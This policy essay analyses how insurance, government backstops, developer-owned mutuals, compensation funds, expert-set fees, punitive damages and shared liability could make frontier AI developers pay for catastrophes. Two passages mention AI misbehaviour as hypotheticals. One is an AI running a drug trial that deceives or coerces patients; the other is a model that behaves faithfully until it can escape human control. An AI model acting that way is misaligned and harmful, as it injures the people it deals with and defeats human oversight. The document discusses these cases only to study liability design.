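Supporters of a backstop claim that it would create monitoring by persuading insurers to enter the market. Trout and colleagues credit the Price-Anderson Act with giving nuclear insurers the confidence to sell cover, and the terrorism insurance program with bringing insurers back after September 11. Terrorism cover had largely disappeared by 2002, according to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan's *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (2005). At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout reports that a market for terrorism risk models has since developed, and that underwriters consider the models very uncertain but better than nothing.

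In both cases, the government imposed legal requirements as well as promising money. The nuclear act required plants to carry insurance and made clear who was liable, and the terrorism act required insurers to offer cover. Trout himself writes that the government had to "strong-arm" insurers in both markets, and that insurers studied the risks once they had to cover them. The requirements may have mattered as much as the public money.

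A public backstop for losses above a single policy's limit changes little for the insurer that sold the policy. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer owes at most that much, whether or not the government pays the rest. A backstop helps insurers much more when one event could trigger many policies, as in the earlier example of 10,000 businesses using the same model. Insurers drawn into that market might check how their clients use AI, but they would have little access to the developer's safety work.

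Insurers have also been slow to take on more of the nuclear risk. They offered $140 million of liability cover at the time of Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That is roughly $600 million in today's money, and they now offer $500 million. ANI's members do pass less of the risk on to other insurers than they used to, which Trout reads as growing confidence. But Congress has gradually shifted costs to insurers in the terrorism program, for example by cutting the government's share of losses above the deductible from 90 to 80 percent. An AI backstop could raise its attachment point on a fixed schedule, so that a low starting point for a young market did not become permanent.

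The government could also help insurers monitor developers. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from classified tests of how much a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. No private evaluator could produce these scores, and they concern the disasters that insurers covering only limited losses have least reason to investigate. A government that would pay for those disasters has a financial reason to run the tests, but it may not act on that reason. Federal regulators had the same reason to examine thrifts in the 1980s and did too little.

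### A mutual insurer owned by developers

The mutual insurer that Dattani and his colleagues proposed in September 2026 would have developers monitor one another. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the Philadelphia fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which encouraged members to build in brick. Oxford Law Blogs describes a closer parallel, the mutuals that insure many of the largest American law firms, which compete fiercely for clients.

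Trout described in 2025 how a law could lead developers to form such a mutual. It would require the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and bar them from using a captive that insured only its parent. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual or buy from a pool that the government forced insurers to set up, probably at a higher price. With the losses in the earlier example, $2 billion of cover would make the mutual responsible for $24 million of expected loss a year per developer, or 15 percent of the total.

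A larger mutual would give its members more reason to monitor each other. Suppose five developers with the risks in that example jointly insure the first $20 billion of any member's losses. If one doubles its risk, the mutual's expected claims rise by $64 million a year. With equal premiums, the other four pay $51 million of that, so they have a strong reason to send inspectors. The careless member pays only $13 million of the $64 million it would have borne without insurance, so the mutual creates moral hazard unless it also charges that member more.

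Whether a backstop would undermine this arrangement depends on the size of loss at which it starts paying. If the government paid for everything above $500 million, the four careful members would have only $9 million a year at stake in the fifth member's conduct. If it paid only above $20 billion, they would still have the full $51 million at stake.

Rivalry is a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for the utilities that set up INPO, most of which sold power in separate regions. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do with INPO. Those engineers would see how a competitor builds its models, so the competitor would want to show them as little as possible. Members might also use safety standards to slow down a rival. Trout argues that a mutual is independent enough to be a real check because no single member controls its board, but that independence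 is not enough if all five members want to release models quickly.

The members might also prefer weak standards because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with common practice in its industry. Trout accepts that a sole insurer could therefore limit claims by keeping the industry's standards low, and might avoid safety research that would raise them. He would remove this incentive by making developers liable without proof of fault, so that meeting a low standard would be no defense.

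Finally, a mutual would find it hard to refuse coverage, which is an insurer's strongest tool. According to Trout, federal law shields insurers from many antitrust claims but not from claims of boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. Any developer it expelled for recklessness could claim that its competitors had conspired against it. INPO could threaten to report a dangerous plant to a regulator with the power to close it. American AI developers need no license to train or release a model, so a mutual would have no one with similar power to report them to.

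## Paying victims without relieving developers

Critics of a backstop want developers to keep paying for the harm they do, and defenders want victims to get their money. A law can do both by setting what a developer pays separately from what a victim receives, which economists call "decoupling". At least four schemes for AI would do this, though none works for every kind of disaster.

### How decoupling works

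In an ordinary lawsuit, the winner receives what the loser pays. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, asked what would happen if the government could keep part of the payment or add to it. In their model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *c*, to minimize

*c* + *p*(*c*) · *F*(*x*) · (*y* + *b*).

Here *p*(*c*) is the chance of an accident, *x* is what a successful victim receives, *y* is what the injurer pays, and *b* is the injurer's legal costs. Victims sue only if *x* exceeds their own legal costs, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that a victim sues.

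Suppose victims' legal costs range evenly from nothing to $100,000 and the injurer's are $10,000. If the injurer pays $60,000 and the victim receives all of it, 60 percent of victims sue, and an accident costs the injurer $42,000 on average. If the injurer instead pays $130,000 and the victim receives $30,000, only 30 percent of victims sue, but the average cost is still $42,000, so the injurer is just as careful and the courts hear half as many cases. Polinsky and Che conclude that the injurer should pay as much as possible, whatever the victim receives. After small accidents, the victim should receive less than the injurer pays. As the harm grows, the best award rises until it exceeds what the injurer can pay, and the government pays the difference.

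A compensation fund would roughly separate what victims receive after an AI disaster from what the developer pays, but Polinsky and Che's reasoning only partly applies. In their model, a larger award helps only by bringing more victims to court, and victims' need for the money doesn't count. The conclusion that the injurer's payment should be high applies better, though Polinsky and Che accept that a smaller payment can be best if injurers dislike risk. Defenders of a liability cap could cite that exception by arguing that AI investors dislike risk.

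Adding public money to awards may lead people to invent losses, which would be easy after a cyberattack that stopped thousands of businesses from trading. It also makes cases harder to settle. A business that lost $1 million would get the full amount at trial, but a developer that can pay 40 cents on the dollar would offer little more than $400,000 to settle. A fund that pays victims directly and sues the developer itself avoids the settlement problem, but people could still invent losses.

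In theory, a government could also make the developer pay for all the harm and give victims nothing. D'Antoni argues this is a mistake when either side could prevent the accident and the injurer could do so more cheaply. For example, a hospital that expected no compensation might buy a second computer network to guard against a danger the developer could have removed for far less.

### Sending the developer the bill

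If the government pays the victims $1 trillion and then takes the developer's $400 billion, taxpayers bear $600 billion, compared with $985 billion under a $15 billion cap. The cap's subsidy disappears, and the developer is as careful as it would be with no backstop.

Investors get none of the certainty they wanted, because providing it would require a cap, and the $385 billion that a cap would let the developer keep is the subsidy. Investors who would fund a risky model only under a cap will still refuse. Victims can count on being paid, and the developer deals with one claimant instead of thousands, but a government that wants a backstop mainly to attract investment would gain little from this scheme.

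The developer's staff and computers may be worth more kept together than sold off in bankruptcy. The government could preserve that value by taking over the company's shares. Leaving the old owners in control while they paid off the debt over decades would be more dangerous, because the owners of a company that owes more than it owns gain from gambling, as the owners of the insolvent thrifts did.

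The scheme works only if developers believe the government will collect. The government would have to prove that the developer was liable, and then resist pleas to spare a company that many businesses and perhaps the military depend on. A developer that sees only a one in ten chance of losing its $400 billion behaves as if it had $40 billion at stake, and the chance of disaster rises to 1.25 percent.

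### The oil spill fund

The United States already has a fund of this kind for oil spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund pays for cleanup and certain damages, and the government can then recover the money from whoever is responsible.

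The act also limits what the spiller owes. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Liability Limits Report 2013* (2013) describes spillers as strictly liable up to that limit. A spiller that pays more can ask the fund to reimburse the difference, so the fund indemnifies spillers above the limit, which restores the subsidy.

However, under the text of the law on GovInfo, the spiller loses this protection if it caused the accident through gross negligence, willful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. The exception for breaking safety rules could be powerful in AI. For example, a law could require $2.65 billion of specified safety work, the amount a developer would choose if it could pay the full $1 trillion, and cap liability at $15 billion for developers that complied.

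Complying would cost the developer $2.65 billion plus less than $10 million of expected liability. A developer that broke the rule would risk its whole $400 billion. Its cheapest option would then be to spend $2.19 billion on safety and accept an expected loss of $500 million, which is about $34 million more than the cost of complying. The developer would therefore comply, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.05 percent, lower than under unlimited liability. But the margin is thin, and the result depends on regulators knowing which precautions work. Weil and Arnold's objection to safe harbors also applies, since a developer would have little reason to fix a danger the rule didn't cover.

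The fund also did not have to pay for the worst spill, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon accident, which released more than 100 million gallons. BP and the other companies responsible paid about $67 billion themselves. The fund could then spend at most $1 billion on one spill, and the limit is now $1.5 billion. If a company with $5 billion caused the same damage today, more than $60 billion would go unpaid.

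A tax on each barrel has supplied most of the fund's money. The tax didn't depend on how safely a company shipped its oil, so the incentive to be careful had to come from the liability rules. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2005 and again in 2019, and the IRS confirmed that it expired again at the end of 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the fund held $9.6 billion in late 2024 and was earning more in interest than it had recently spent. Letting the tax lapse is reasonable if all future spills are small, but $9.6 billion is only about a seventh of what Deepwater Horizon cost.

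### A fee that experts set

Trout's 2024 proposal would require developers to pay a fee once a training run passed a certain level of effective compute, which is the number of calculations it uses, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. In a survey, experts would estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause each kind of disaster within a given time. Their answers would set a scale of fees until the next survey, perhaps a year later. A developer that had skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model.

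Nobody can check most of these answers, because the disasters haven't happened. Trout would therefore reward experts through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer it, and each answer earns a score of

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose experts are asked whether a disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening. If 30 percent say yes and the group predicted that 20 percent would, each yes answer scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and each no answer scores ln(70/80), or −0.13.

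The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results assumes that some colleagues have seen similar ones. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts, and she expects to earn less if she says "no". This works only if she expects most of the others to answer honestly, so Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber developers.

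Developers have much more at stake than the other respondents. If a developer is one of 100 respondents and understates the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by half a percentage point, the average falls by 0.005 percentage points. Its fee for the $985 billion above the cap then falls by $49 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout's simpler remedy is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Each developer could then affect only its rivals' fees and would gain by reporting high risks. Because developers might all agree to report low risks, Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

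The plan has a weakness that these safeguards don't address. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, but compute is a measure of size, like the reactor power output he criticized as a basis for the nuclear indemnity fee. A developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model, while extra safety work would lower it only by reducing the experts' estimate for the whole industry. The table applies the care model to five similar developers, each with a $15 billion cap.

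| What the fee depends on | What the developer acts as if it could lose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed charge) | $15 billion | 3.3% |
| Average risk of the five developers | $212 billion | 0.24% |
| The developer's own risk | $1 trillion | 0.05% |

A fee based on the industry average leaves developers less careful than ordinary liability does. The survey could ask about each developer separately, but the experts would then need to know what each one does in private. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) would leave the pricing to bond investors, who would demand a higher return from riskier developers. The investors would need the same private information, and the bonds are designed for present-day systems that behave unpredictably, not for existential threats.

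Politicians may also set the fee too low, as Congress did with bank premiums. An AI fee would rest on much weaker evidence than those premiums, so developers would find it easier to argue for a discount.

Trout would use the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under his formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $1 million from each of five developers would get $25 million in total, including $20 million of public money, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get no public money. This rewards research that several rivals want, but money spent on research can't also pay victims. Even if the government saved the fees instead, at a 0.05 percent chance of disaster five developers would pay a total of about $2.5 billion a year, and saving $985 billion would take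 400 years, so the government would have to borrow to pay victims either way.

### The vaccine program's flat charge

Under the federal vaccine injury program, which Congress created in 1986, people injured by a covered vaccine can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, and the law blocks most lawsuits against the manufacturer. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The rate is the same regardless of the manufacturer's safety record.

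Neither the tax nor the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers much reason to be careful, so safety depends heavily on the Food and Drug Administration. No one can sell a vaccine until the agency licenses it, usually after trials on thousands of people. A similar program for AI would pay victims, but it would weaken liability without a licensing regulator to take its place.

### Punitive damages for near misses

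In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money through lawsuits over smaller accidents. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some become ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries but not the chance that the same flaw could have caused a catastrophe.

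In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the punitive damages for one plaintiff as

*S* = *N* · (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) · (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total loss that courts can compensate. *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the danger by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

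If the model had a 0.1 percent chance of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, and the developer could not have paid $600 billion of the damage, *N* is 0.1 percent of $600 billion, or $600 million. A patient whose injury was of average relevance and accounted for $1 million of the $10 million total harm would receive $60 million in punitive damages. The state could keep most of that for future victims without weakening the deterrent. When Polinsky and Che wrote, Colorado, Florida and Iowa already took a share of some punitive awards, leaving the plaintiff with 25 to 67 percent.

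The formula can undercharge developers, depending on how courts measure *C*ₜ. Weil defines it as expected harm but says courts could estimate it from the harm the system has done. If a dangerous model has only a 20 percent chance of causing a small accident first, the developer would then pay the $600 million only one time in five, for an expected bill of $120 million. To correct this, courts would have to use the harm expected before release, which would make the award after an accident five times as large.

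Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his scheme would work poorly if developers expect few warning accidents. He also sees a risk that developers would prevent those accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a model might be the most dangerous of all and still never give anyone a reason to sue. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

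The law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow this. Trout warns that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process.

Courts would also need an estimate of *N*. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He is right, but this weakens his and Arnold's objection to a tax on AI risk, that nobody can measure the risk beforehand. An accident would help evaluators decide which dangers to study, but under Weil's rules they would still have to estimate the risk as it appeared when the developer trained or released the model.

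### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that other developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against a failed member. If one of five developers worth $400 billion each caused the trillion-dollar disaster, it would lose everything and the other four would pay $150 billion each. Victims would get the full amount without public money.

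The responsible developer would still have only $400 billion to lose, so any extra safety would have to come from its rivals. If one developer's chance of disaster rose by a tenth of a percentage point, each of the others would expect to lose another $150 million. Friedman thinks they would respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing to outside audits or forming a mutual insurer, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this cooperation. But each rival would prefer that the others pay. A $200 million inspection program that prevented the increase would reduce the four rivals' expected losses by $600 million in total, but by only $150 million each, so none of them would pay for it alone.

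Friedman would set each rival's share by its riskiness, using figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These figures measure a developer's size better than its care, so the formula has the same fault as Trout's fee and could charge a large, cautious developer more than a small, reckless one.

Friedman thinks the cleanest way to prevent moral hazard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before anyone else pays. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or send its staff to a less scrupulous one. So he considers having rivals start paying earlier, perhaps as a loan that the developer must repay. Without repayment, a $15 billion threshold for rivals' payments would protect the developer as much as a liability cap would, at its rivals' expense. If the government took over the failed company's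 shares instead, the research could continue while the owners still lost everything.

The rivals might also be unable to pay. A disaster that frightened customers away from AI could reduce each rival's value to $100 billion. Taking all of it would bankrupt the whole industry and still leave victims $200 billion short. In a discussion of his proposal, Weil estimated that this sort of shared liability would increase the largest loss that companies could cover by less than tenfold. The problem would be worse if a start-up with $5 billion caused the disaster, because the four large companies would then owe almost $250 billion each. They would therefore have a strong reason to keep start-ups from building frontier models at all.

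### When nobody is left to collect

A compensation fund and shared liability both make companies pay after a disaster, so neither can deter them from risking a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. A fee, or punitive damages for a near miss, could deter them because the developer pays beforehand, but the amounts quickly become too large to pay. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one in a million chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. At five in a million, the expected cost is $400 billion, which is everything the developer owns, so charging it as a fee would in effect be a ban.

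Chen and Hua find a similar limit to liability in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, which models products such as self-driving cars. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society, partly by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy. This supports some of Weil's case for extra damages. But when companies can aim research specifically at extreme risks, they find that liability can't produce the best result and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

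In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability for frontier AI is inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs. They would have to judge the same uncertain dangers as the experts in Trout's survey, but they could stop a training run without first agreeing on a price for it.
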